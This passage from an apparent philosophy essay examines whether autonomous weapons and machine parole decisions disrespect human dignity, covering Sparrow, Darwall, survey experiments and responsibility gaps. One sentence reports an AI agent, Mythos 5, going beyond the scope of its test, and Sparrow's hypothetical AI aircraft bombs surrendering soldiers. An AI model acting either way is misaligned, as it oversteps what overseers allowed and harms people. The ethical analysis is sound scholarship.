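Nagel published "War and Massacre" in 1972, during the Vietnam War. He wanted to explain why some acts in war, such as killing civilians to make their government surrender, are wrong even if they would save more lives than they take. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow quotes Nagel's central principle that whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". On this principle, the act should show an attitude to him and not only to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that he is its object.

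The principle allows some killing. A soldier who shoots a man throwing grenades is responding to what that man is doing, and could tell him that it was one or the other of them. Nagel thought a rescuer could likewise tell a man in a burning building that saving several others meant leaving him behind. But nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its victims in this way, because the point of killing them was to pressure their government.

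Under the principle, an act must respond to something about the person that makes the act appropriate, such as the fact that they are throwing grenades, and it must express someone's attitude towards them. A human soldier's decision usually does both, but a machine could pick out the person throwing grenades without having an attitude towards anyone.

### Sparrow's missing relationship

Sparrow expected the usual objection to autonomous weapons, that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians, to fail in some settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilians to hit. He explained in *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016) that he wanted to know what could still justify people's horror at such weapons if they chose their targets well.

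Sparrow answered that the relationship Nagel described would be missing. When attackers ask whether someone is a legitimate target, they acknowledge the person's humanity by allowing that this person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow wrote that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in some sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. Better target recognition would not change this.

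Sparrow also calls the relationship "fundamentally a relationship between agents" and describes those agents as members of Kant's kingdom of ends, which is open to any rational being. He warns against talking as though the robot does the killing, but makes an exception for artificial intelligences that really are moral agents.

If the weapon is a moral agent, as the substitution test supposes, then someone does decide whether the target should die and can consider whether the target has a right to be spared. The relationship between agents exists, and the objection lapses. Strictly, Sparrow's exception concerns only who does the killing, and he doesn't say that a killing by such a machine would be respectful. But he describes the relationship as one between agents, so he would find it hard to say that it was still missing.

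Some of Sparrow's wording suggests a stricter view. He writes of the "absence of human intention" and of respect for the humanity of our enemies. However, he calls Nagel's account essentially Kantian, and Kant's "humanity" does not mean the human species. Unless Sparrow can say why the intention must be a human being's, his is a missing-feature argument in which the missing feature is moral agency. His separate argument from social convention might still apply to an AI moral agent.

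In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff applies Sparrow's idea to courts. A judge and a defendant can give each other reasons, and the judge may come to see the importance of something nobody had listed beforehand. Pfaff thinks this allows for mercy. He says only persons can show respect for other persons, but adds "so far at least", which leaves open the same possibility as Sparrow's exception. The exchange of reasons he describes also sounds less distinctively human than it did when he wrote in 2019. A language model could respond to Marsh's reasons and take into account a consideration that no programmer had anticipated, though it remains in doubt whether Marsh would be talking to an agent.

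### Tools, partial agents and full agents

If an autonomous weapon is not a moral agent, we may be able to think of it as a tool. Sparrow compares it with a cruise missile. An officer who launches a missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away probably doesn't know whom she will kill. When soldiers lay a landmine, who will step on it isn't even settled yet. If people who use missiles and mines can still stand in Nagel's relationship to their victims, an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon can stand in that relationship to the people it kills. Sparrow notes that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy about missiles and mines.

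A parole service that used a simple scoring formula would be in the same position as the officer. Its officials would have decided in advance that people with certain records should stay in prison, and they could defend that decision to Marsh.

At the other extreme, a machine that was a full moral agent could itself have this relationship with the person it decides about. A commander who sends out a human sniper doesn't need an attitude toward each person the sniper shoots, because the sniper can have one. An AI moral agent could have that attitude in the sniper's place.

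Sparrow points out that the more people praise a weapon for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it connects the commander closely enough to the people it kills. Such a partial agent may have enough agency, or imitate agency well enough, to interrupt the commander's intention, but if it isn't a moral agent, it can't replace the commander in the relationship with those people.

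When a weapon kills someone, we can ask why it killed this person rather than someone else. If the weapon was a mine, the officer can answer that anyone crossing the field was advancing on her position. A full agent could give its own reason. In the manuscript of *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow defines autonomous weapons as complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom they will attack and why. The officer may therefore not know why such a weapon chose this person. Its programming will explain the choice, but if the weapon can't treat anything as a reason, nobody had a reason for choosing this person in particular.

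The same could happen to Marsh if officials bought a system trained on thousands of past parole cases and it correctly refused Marsh parole. The officials could say why they trusted the system, but not why it refused. The system might print an explanation, but unless the system were an agent, that explanation would not be its reason for deciding, and might not be the officials' reason either.

The relationship between the person in charge and the person affected probably depends less on how much agency an intermediary has than on whether the intermediary makes the choice on grounds the person in charge doesn't know. A police dog has more agency than a landmine, but when a handler sets a dog on a suspect, the handler is clearly the one using force, because the handler chose the suspect. If the handler released the dog into a crowd to bite whoever it found suspicious, the connection between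 the handler and the person bitten would be much weaker.

If so, the objection gets stronger as machines take over more of the judgement, and lapses only if they become full moral agents. Many AI agents of 2026 seem to fall in between. They make plans their users didn't foresee, as Mythos 5 did when it went beyond the scope of its test, but nobody has shown that they are moral agents. Officials could also avoid the problem by going back to a simpler system whose grounds for each decision they understood and endorsed.

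Sparrow was unsure how many weapons fall in the middle. He thought some of those in development in 2016 had no agency and so counted as tools. His later *Robots and Respect Revisited* turns from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. The middle case is likely to matter more there, because a commander who hands over a whole operation also gives up many choices, including some about what to attack and when.

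### Whether a missing relationship is a wrong

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who had earlier helped develop the right-reasons argument, replied to Sparrow in the same journal with an article also titled *Robots and Respect*. They called the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory", and so unable to show that only autonomous weapons are wrong. Sparrow had already granted much of this for weapons that are merely tools. The reply is less convincing for weapons that are partial agents, because they can select victims on grounds that the officer doesn't know, unlike a cruise missile aimed at coordinates.

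Like Kahn, Jenkins and Purves argue that using autonomous weapons can show respect if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Pfaff makes a similar point using the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a policy sometimes benefits a person and never harms them, those who follow it can claim to act for that person's sake. Pfaff concludes that using a more precise weapon can show respect even when the machine breaks the relationship. These arguments, like Kahn's cases, don't help when the machine and the human are equally accurate.

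Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer a different reply in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggesting that Sparrow may have misunderstood Nagel's argument. On their reading, attackers respect a man when they target him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and disrespect him when they target him for his ethnicity or for being in a certain place. A sophisticated weapon could make that distinction. But this reading keeps only the first of Nagel's two requirements. Nagel also wrote that the act should show an attitude to the person, and a weapon doesn't have an attitude just because it picks the right people.

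A further difficulty for Sparrow is that a rockslide has no relationship with the soldiers it buries, yet it doesn't wrong them. Anyone who thinks the lack of a relationship wrongs the victims has to show that they were owed one and that some agent failed to provide it.

Sparrow answered that some weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets. Skerker and his co-authors objected that poison gas and napalm are on the usual list of such weapons because they cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. But they agreed with Sparrow that a weapon's inability to acknowledge its targets' humanity was a problem, and tried to find a better explanation of why.

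### What soldiers give up to one another

Their explanation starts from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to attack each other and equally open to attack, whichever side is in the right. People normally have a claim against others not to be killed, but according to Skerker and colleagues, soldiers give up part of that claim when they take on the role. They give it up only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and those soldiers do the same for them. It would still be wrong for a civilian to shoot them.

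This follows from a general duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, so it doesn't require a soldier to sign anything. For the same reason, the police don't wrong a tourist by making her obey lawful orders.

The argument against autonomous weapons then runs roughly as follows:

1. Deliberately killing an enemy soldier wrongs that soldier, unless the soldier has given up the relevant claim to whoever does the targeting.
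2. Soldiers can give up this claim only to beings that are able to have duties.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot have duties.
4. A commander's permission to attack does not include permission to pass the targeting to something that cannot have duties.
5. Therefore a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to target enemy soldiers wrongs them.

The second premise assumes that the holder of a permission can choose whether to use it, so nobody can give a toaster permission to do anything. An executive can't hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter, because she isn't mature enough to take on his responsibilities.

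On this account, the officer who deploys the machine commits the wrong. A wounded soldier has no good reason to resent the enemy who shot him, because both accepted the same terms. If a machine shot him, he can resent the officer who sent it, because she broke those terms. The account also fixes a weakness in the right-reasons argument. Many human soldiers kill out of hatred or fear, so requiring good motives might favour replacing them with machines. Skerker and colleagues require only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it. Even a bored and indifferent parole board would therefore meet a requirement that an accurate scoring program would fail.

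They consider a dilemma much like the one about tools and agents. If the weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is a tool, and the commander does the killing. If it can follow them, perhaps it is a moral agent and soldiers can give up their claims to it after all. They accept the point about simple weapons, but reply that soldiers break the rules for several reasons, such as mistaking a camera for a gun, reacting too slowly, or misjudging how much a civilian's life matters. An advanced weapon could avoid enough mistakes of perception and timing to follow the rules as well as people do without any capacity for moral judgement, so their objection applies precisely to such partial agents.

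Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers give up their claims to "other human agents alone", but they later explain that they mean agents that can reason about morality and understand its authority, not "humans per se, or humans by fiat". They list further requirements for having duties, including interests of one's own and an appreciation of other people's rights. They think this takes a sense of what one's own life is worth, which comes from having projects and knowing that one will die. They say that machines will never have these experiences but, as with Heyns's "never", they would be wrong if an AI system did.

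However, such a system would not automatically have permission to kill, because being able to receive a permission is different from having received one. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a client who lets her accountant see her tax records. The accountant may not send them to another firm, even though that firm can also have duties. Soldiers would likewise have to accept a practice that included AI combatants, and it isn't obvious what they would get in return, since an AI combatant that didn't mind being destroyed would give up very little.

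Skerker and colleagues don't defend the moral equality of combatants in the paper. Some philosophers reject this doctrine because they think soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no permission to kill anyone. The account is meant to explain why many people recoil from these weapons, and it could do that even if the doctrine were false. But the doctrine would have to be true for the account to show that the weapons wrong anyone.

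The argument can be extended to Marsh's case, since it already covers the police and other officials. Citizens give up some claims to officials who enforce just laws, and a machine that couldn't have duties could not be such an official. But the argument is weaker for parole than for killing, because a human judge has already sentenced Marsh to twelve years and refusing parole leaves that sentence in force. It would apply more clearly to a machine that passed the sentence.

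### The authority to make demands

The philosopher Stephen Darwall offers another way to describe what Marsh might want. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone nearby a reason to help. Or you could demand that the person get off your foot. The demand gives them a different kind of reason, one that depends on your authority to make it and on whether they are answerable to you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal because one person addresses them to another. He thinks the dignity of persons includes the authority to demand respect from one another.

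Marsh can enter facts into a scoring program but can't meaningfully demand a fair hearing from it, because it can't recognise that Marsh is entitled to one. Marsh could make that demand of the officials who run the program, but they may never have looked at the case.

Darwall bases the authority to make demands on the ability to take part in this kind of exchange, not on being human. To take part, an AI system would need to understand a demand, judge whether it was legitimate, and hold itself to it if it was. Such a system could recognise Marsh's authority and would also have some authority of its own. Darwall argues that when we make a moral demand of someone, we presuppose that they share the same basic standing. People who demanded fairness from an AI judge would therefore have to accept that it could make moral demands of them, such as not to lie to it.

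Reacting to demands would not be enough for recognition. A chatbot that apologises to everyone who complains, for example, hasn't recognised anyone's authority. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they will need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot could do this by treating blame as a signal to change its behaviour. For Darwall, it would also have to see that the person blaming it had a right to do so, and be able to object when they didn't.

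Being a moral agent also gives someone much less authority than a parole board has. A stranger at the hearing can demand that the board treat Marsh fairly, but can't decide whether Marsh goes free. The board members have that power because the law gave it to them. If an AI system became a moral agent, Marsh could no longer object that it was unable to recognise another person, but the system would still need someone to give it the right to decide.

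### Whether the real complaint is about consciousness

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suggests that none of this identifies what really disturbs people. He imagines a sophisticated weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life, which deliberates about how to do so and risks its own destruction to avoid killing anyone. He suspects that critics such as Heyns would still object if it killed someone, on the grounds that it has no phenomenal consciousness. On this view, people are objecting to the use of violence against a conscious being by something that experiences nothing.

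Haiden draws on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who grounds dignity in consciousness, to explain why this recognition might matter. A waiter has his own view of the world, in which his customers are background characters, just as he may be in theirs. Respecting him means treating him as someone with such a view. Haiden argues that a machine without experiences could take great care to preserve people but could not appreciate them in this way.

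The substitution test can separate consciousness from moral agency, starting with a decider that is conscious but not a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues say that an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them. Dogs and children are conscious, and sending them still seems wrong, so consciousness alone does not remove the complaint.

Suppose the decider is a moral agent but experiences nothing. If Semler is right, it could still treat Marsh's point of view as a reason for release. Someone might reply that only a being with its own point of view can really grasp that another being has one. This reply is close to Véliz's claim about pain and no easier to settle. If the reply is right, consciousness matters because recognition depends on it, and a conscious AI moral agent would meet the requirement.

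Haiden doubts his own proposal shows that machine decisions necessarily violate dignity. Critics say a victim can't plead with a machine, for instance, but he points out that a machine built to accept surrender might do so more reliably than frightened or vengeful soldiers. He concludes that we first have to settle which acts express proper concern for conscious beings.

He also thinks that if we discovered another form of life as richly conscious as we are, critics of autonomous weapons would probably say that we shouldn't use the weapons against it either. This counts against the humans-only argument, because it means the wrong doesn't depend on the victims being human. A critic who accepts this would need a separate reason to insist that the decider must be human.

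## What handing a decision to a machine expresses

The way people handle a decision can be insulting even when the decision is right. A company that dismisses an employee of thirty years by text message may have good grounds, but the employee can still resent the text. Marsh might similarly complain that the parole service's officials, by leaving the case to a machine, treated Marsh as not worth a human being's time.

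This complaint is against the people who handed over the decision, so it doesn't depend on what the machine understands. Sparrow uses this kind of argument as a fallback. If an autonomous weapon is only a tool, the officer who sends it may still have a relationship with the people it kills, but Sparrow thinks that relationship is disrespectful.

### How convention shapes respect

Nagel acknowledged in "War and Massacre" that what respect requires depends partly on convention. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow develops this point using the treatment of corpses. An army that mutilates the enemy's dead doesn't make them suffer, but it commits a war crime because mutilation expresses contempt for them. Societies differ on which acts count as mutilation. Herodotus tells of Greeks who were horrified at the idea of eating their dead fathers, and of a people called the Callatiae who ate theirs and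 were just as horrified at the idea of burning them. Both peoples believed in honouring the dead, and Sparrow thinks this duty is much harder to revise than the customs that specify how to fulfil it.

His argument about weapons has the same structure:

1. We must treat even our enemies in ways that respect their humanity.
2. Shared social understandings partly settle which ways of treating people are respectful.
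3. Most people now feel that sending a machine to kill someone is deeply disrespectful.
4. Therefore anyone who now sends a machine to kill someone disrespects that person.

Sparrow writes that to expose people to being killed by a robot is to "treat them like vermin". Defenders of autonomous weapons had argued that a missile does the same harm whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow answers that when an officer sends an autonomous weapon, the officer's weapon is the whole machine rather than the missile it fires, and that using the machine can be disrespectful even if the missile is a familiar one.

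The third premise needs evidence. In the 2013 American survey that Sparrow cites, 55 per cent of respondents opposed weapons that choose their own targets, and 39 per cent were strongly opposed. In a 2021 survey that Human Rights Watch reported, 61 per cent were opposed. About two-thirds of the opponents, or around 40 per cent of all respondents, agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The rest of the opposition may have come from other worries, such as mistakes or an arms race. Many people evidently find killing by machine repugnant, but the convention is much less settled than the one about corpses.

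### When the objection would lapse

If the objection rests on convention, it lapses when attitudes change. Sparrow accepts in a note that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to autonomous weapons as they once got used to artillery and submarines, and that his argument would then lapse. The weapons would not have to improve for this to happen.

Conversely, engineers might build an AI moral agent while most people still found it degrading to be killed or jailed by a machine. Sparrow suspects that outrage at killing by robots is more likely to grow than to fade, because people have social and psychological incentives to maintain the distinction between "us" and "them". If we gave Marsh's decider every mental capacity of a parole board member in the substitution test, this objection would still apply for as long as the convention lasted. It differs from the humans-only argument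 because the convention could change.

If people find machine decisions degrading because they think machines are mindless, good evidence of a machine with a mind might change the convention. But some of the insult may come from how little effort is involved. A dismissal by text message is insulting partly because it takes the sender so little effort. Leaving Marsh's case to an AI moral agent that could hear a thousand parole cases at once might take just as little effort and express the same indifference.

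### How much a convention can justify

Jenkins and Purves, in their reply to Sparrow, accepted that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it, but added that only some of the many things that sway public opinion bear on what is right. Some conventions about respect deserve no deference. In parts of the segregated American South, officials barred Black police officers from arresting white people, and many white people would have found such an arrest degrading. A city that ignored this convention did not wrong white suspects. If AI systems became moral agents, the belief that being judged by one is degrading might start to look like the same sort of prejudice, unless someone could give a better reason for it.

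Conventions can matter even when no good reason lies behind them. Guests who take off their shoes where custom requires it show respect for their hosts, even if nobody remembers how the custom began. But reasons like this are easily outweighed. A paramedic who runs in with boots on to treat a heart attack does not disrespect the family. If autonomous weapons spared civilians whom soldiers would have killed, the convention against using them would seem a similarly weak reason not to use them.

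Sparrow concedes that resting the case on convention makes it much weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify an international treaty against them. He points out that most people now regard chemical weapons as evil in themselves, though many once thought them a legitimate means of war, and that it took a long moral argument to change this. Some opponents of a ban want to see how autonomous weapons perform first. Sparrow replies that their performance is irrelevant if using them at all is disrespectful.

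A weak reason can also be decisive when little weighs against it. Because a life is at stake, the paramedic's boots don't matter. When a machine and a human are equally accurate, choosing the human causes no deaths through worse decisions, so the insult may only have to outweigh savings in time and money. But those savings can also involve respect. If the parole service used a machine to clear a backlog, it could argue that leaving prisoners in their cells for months without a hearing would be the greater insult.

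### Experiments on the machine's perceived mind

Psychologists have studied what people dislike about machine decisions. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray recruited participants online in the United States and Canada, usually about 240 for each study. In most of the studies, they gave some participants a human decider and others a machine. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that decider to make the decision.

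In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, participants read about parole decisions being made by either a state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet. The average acceptability rating was 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for CompNet, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Participants also rated the decider's ability to think and feel. The committee averaged 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling, while CompNet averaged 2.73 and 1.20. When Bigman and Gray adjusted for these ratings, the gap in acceptability shrank by about 60 per cent. In most of their military and medical studies, the same adjustment left a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

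This fits the missing-feature argument, but the parole study did not hold accuracy equal. Its description of the committee mentioned legal and mental health experts, while its description of CompNet mentioned calculations and estimates, so participants could reasonably have expected the committee to decide better. The statistical adjustment is also weak evidence of a cause, because someone who already dislikes machine decisions may rate the machine's mind lower as a result.

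Bigman and Gray also tried directly to make the machine seem to have more of a mind. They had 240 participants listen to a medical computer that would decide whether a child should have risky surgery. Some heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, while others heard it say in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised the average rating of the computer's ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

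Almost all the aversion remained, but the study could not show how people would react to a machine they believed had a mind, so it is less of a problem for the missing-feature argument than it looks. Participants rated the machine's capacity to feel at 1.95, so most still believed it felt very little. Those in the other medical studies rated the human doctor's at about 4. Bigman and Gray describe the result as inconclusive and suggest that the expressive voice may have made the computer seem both more qualified and more eerie, with the two effects cancelling out.

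Another of their studies resembles the substitution test in reverse. Nearly 500 people read about a Colonel Jones, who decided whether to order a drone strike. The descriptions varied in how well he could think and feel. Participants rated him 3.27 when he had a high capacity for thought and 2.71 when he had a low one. For feeling, the ratings were 3.24 and 2.76. People therefore hold a lack of mind against human deciders too, as the missing-feature argument predicts. But even the lower ratings were well above the 1.90 that a computer received in a similar scenario. The study doesn't show whether participants gave weight to his being human in itself or assumed that even a cold and unreflective colonel must have some feelings.

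In another drone study, people preferred the human about as strongly whether the strike killed a terrorist or four children on their way to school. When Bigman and Gray told participants that a doctor and a computer each had a 75 per cent success rate and asked who should decide, only 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. In Kant's terms, most of these participants put a price on having a human decide, since they would give it up for a high enough success rate.

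People may also expect machines to have the wrong values. Utilitarians judge acts by their overall results and may accept harm to one person for a greater benefit to others. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect artificial moral advisers to lean this way, and that they distrust advisers who do. This aversion relates to dignity because people worry that the decider will trade them off against other goods. But the worry is about which decisions a machine would make, so it should fade if a machine reliably refused such trades.

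### Experiments on judges

Legal scholars have studied a related attitude, how fair people think a procedure is. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a claim for a refund on a camera, was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision was made by either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. On a seven-point scale of fairness, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58.

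The fairness gap was not significantly wider for the prison sentence than for the camera. If people were mainly reacting to an affront to dignity, we would expect them to mind a machine deciding ten years of someone's life more than a machine deciding a $2,500 refund. The gap may therefore have more to do with ordinary doubts about computers than with dignity.

Chen and colleagues looked for those doubts by asking participants how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap in the bail experiment, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, and beliefs about understanding and voice for 12 per cent and only 2 per cent respectively. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly. But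 they show how hard it is to hold accuracy equal in an experiment, since many participants apparently didn't believe the algorithm was as good as the judge.

A hearing also improved the ratings, by about 0.3 points in each experiment, with no clear evidence that it helped human judges more than algorithms. This counts somewhat against the view that a hearing before a machine is an empty ritual. According to a feature in The Nation (2026), robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument, because they only compute and do not deliberate. The participants seem to have valued a hearing anyway, though they were reading about someone else's case and might have felt differently about their own.

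More recent experiments add a third option, in which a human makes the final decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 2026) tested this with 7,651 participants and found that it eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human gave the case very little scrutiny. Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) also found that people rated such hybrid decisions much like human ones. Their participants rated AI judges as less fair both in procedure and in "interactional" terms, which researchers usually take to include whether a decider treats people with courtesy and respect. This result therefore bears more directly on the dignity objection than most.

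Adding a person was enough to satisfy people in the hybrid cases. This may not support the human-relationship reading, because a judge who barely looks at the file has hardly any relationship with the defendant. If participants wanted someone to understand John and respond to him, a thorough review should have reassured them much more than a brief one. A human's presence may instead matter as a symbol, which would fit Sparrow's account, or because it gives people someone to hold responsible. The 2026 study also describes the risk of "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A parole service could silence Marsh's complaint by adding an official's signature, without giving Marsh any more consideration.

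The symbol works better for some people than for others. The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. If convention settles what is respectful, someone has to choose whose convention counts, and it seems wrong to let the majority choose for a defendant who doesn't share its view.

In medicine, people also seem to want a human involved. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, and 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted cautious use with significant human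 oversight. People could give these answers on almost any ground for the dignity objection, or simply because they fear mistakes.

### The same words from a human and a machine

Some of the clearest evidence that people value a human source comes from research on emotional support. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told some of them that a human had written it and others that AI had. People who believed the reply came from a human found it more empathic and supportive, and it gave them more positive feelings. When they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, they valued the reply less. ScienceBlog reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's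 response rather than get one from AI immediately.

This design is close to the substitution test because it keeps the AI-written replies fixed and changes only what people believe about their source. However, a participant who learns that a reply came from AI learns that its author isn't human and probably also concludes that its author doesn't care, so the design doesn't separate the two. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. A missing capacity would explain this pattern fairly well, because a sender that feels nothing cannot honestly claim to share anyone's sadness. But the pattern is also consistent with people wanting sympathy from a human in particular.

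People can still benefit a lot from talking to a machine. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes AI support as potentially "remarkably satisfying", partly because human listeners get distracted, impatient and tired. Support also differs from judgement. Marsh might want sympathy from a friend but not from a parole board, whose job is to decide fairly.

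In some roles, people even prefer a decision-maker without human motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans at upholding moral rules that others had already settled. One such task is checking whether a company's suppliers use forced labour. Participants preferred AI because they thought it had no ulterior motives. If this attitude extends to prisons, people might accept a machine that applies fixed conditions for release but not one that weighs Marsh's remorse. They might also trust a machine less if it became a moral agent with aims of its own.

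### Why surveys cannot settle what respect requires

On most grounds for the dignity objection, public opinion is at most evidence of whether machine decisions wrong people. If respect requires moral understanding, a decision-maker without it fails to show respect even if everyone is content. Widespread discomfort likewise doesn't create a wrong if respect has no such requirement. A large majority might be uncomfortable because of science fiction films, or because they are responding to something morally important.

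Sparrow's argument from convention is different because he holds that shared attitudes help to make an act disrespectful. Surveys could therefore support his third premise, but only if researchers asked whether people regard the decision as an insult to the person it is about. Most of the researchers above asked about acceptability or fairness instead. Even with a clear answer, the first two premises would still need philosophical argument. Researchers could use a survey to find out whether people regard killing by machine as treating someone like vermin, but not to settle how much weight that deserves against other moral reasons.

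No experiment has yet presented people with a machine they accept as a moral agent. Researchers could at least describe one to participants. They could vary separately whether the decider is human and whether it understands and cares, and tell participants that all the deciders are equally accurate. If people objected only to the deciders that lacked understanding, the missing-feature argument would better explain their attitudes. If they objected to the machine in every version, that would favour the humans-only argument, or perhaps show only that they didn't believe the description.

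## Answering for a decision and being held to account

People may have accepted hybrid court decisions because a human was there to take responsibility. Marsh's complaint about the parole system could similarly be that a machine has refused release and nobody will have to answer for it.

Accountability matters in any organisation, whether or not dignity is at stake. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) treat it as part of good government. Citizens can trust a public body only if they can trace its decisions through responsible officials to the people they elected, and officials behave better when someone can reward or punish them. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink". They argue that ethics sinks come from design decisions and not from AI as such. A parole service could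 avoid one by keeping clear human lines of accountability and making sure its staff can check that the system works.

If this were the whole case for accountability, Marsh would have no special claim to it, and a service that kept its decisions lawful and reliable some other way could drop it without wronging anyone. The dignity objection needs a stronger claim, that Marsh personally has a right to someone who can answer for the refusal. Sparrow (2007) makes such a claim about war in *Killer Robots*. He calls it "a minimal expression of respect" for our enemies that someone should accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, or at least that we could hold someone responsible. He adds that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

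Most writing on responsibility is about harmful mistakes, while the dignity objection covers correct decisions too. But Marsh can't tell in advance whether this decision is a mistake. A surgeon who did everything right still owes the family an account of why the patient died, and the family doesn't have to prove a mistake before asking for one. The board and the system also both make mistakes, and the fact that they make them equally often doesn't settle what either can offer a person it has wrongly kept in prison.

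### Three candidates for the blame

Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. The argument he builds on this case runs roughly as follows:

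1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers cannot fairly bear this responsibility.
3. The officer who sent it cannot fairly bear it either.
4. The weapon itself cannot bear it.
5. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

The first premise allows for accidents, since any war includes some deaths for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

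The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable, but not when it chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. An army could still punish the officer out of respect for the victims, but that would be unfair to the officer.

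Both steps depend on his view that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That view is too strong, because a manager who tells an accountant to commit fraud shares the blame even though the accountant was free to refuse. Several philosophers also reply, according to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024), that whoever deployed an unpredictable machine could have chosen not to.

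This reply works well against an army that sends out a reckless weapon, but less well against the parole service, because Marsh's system is as accurate as the board. The officials who chose it weren't careless, so it is hard to blame them for its occasional mistakes. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

The Gradient's essay on punishing robots describes Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's case for accepting such gaps, which treats autonomous weapons like other engineered products. If a bridge properly designed to survive a 500-year storm collapses in a thousand-year one, nobody is to blame, and we go on building bridges. The essay replies that we don't think about soldiers this way. Better training might reduce the number of war crimes a battalion commits, but a soldier who still commits one deserves blame, because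 the soldier chose to. Anyone who compares the parole system to a bridge therefore has to say that it makes no real choice about Marsh, which is just what Semler found objectionable about using one.

Moral agency would undermine the fourth premise. Sparrow defends it by arguing that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us. If we later learned it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He grants that a machine like this would be a full "moral person" and could be responsible for what it did, though he believes no machine ever will be.

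An AI system might be a full moral agent without meeting this standard. The fourth premise claims both that the machine is not responsible and that nobody can hold it responsible. The first claim is false of a full moral agent, but the second might still be true of one that feels nothing. Being responsible and being held responsible are separate for humans too. A hit-and-run driver whom the police never find is responsible for a death, although nobody holds the driver responsible. People also hold a scapegoat responsible for something the scapegoat didn't do.

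Giving reasons that one stands behind is also a separate matter. A company spokesperson can recite the reasons for a dismissal without having made the decision or even agreeing with it. Marsh could want the parole system to be responsible for the refusal, to stand behind its reasons, and to face the consequences if those reasons were bad.

### Standing behind a reason

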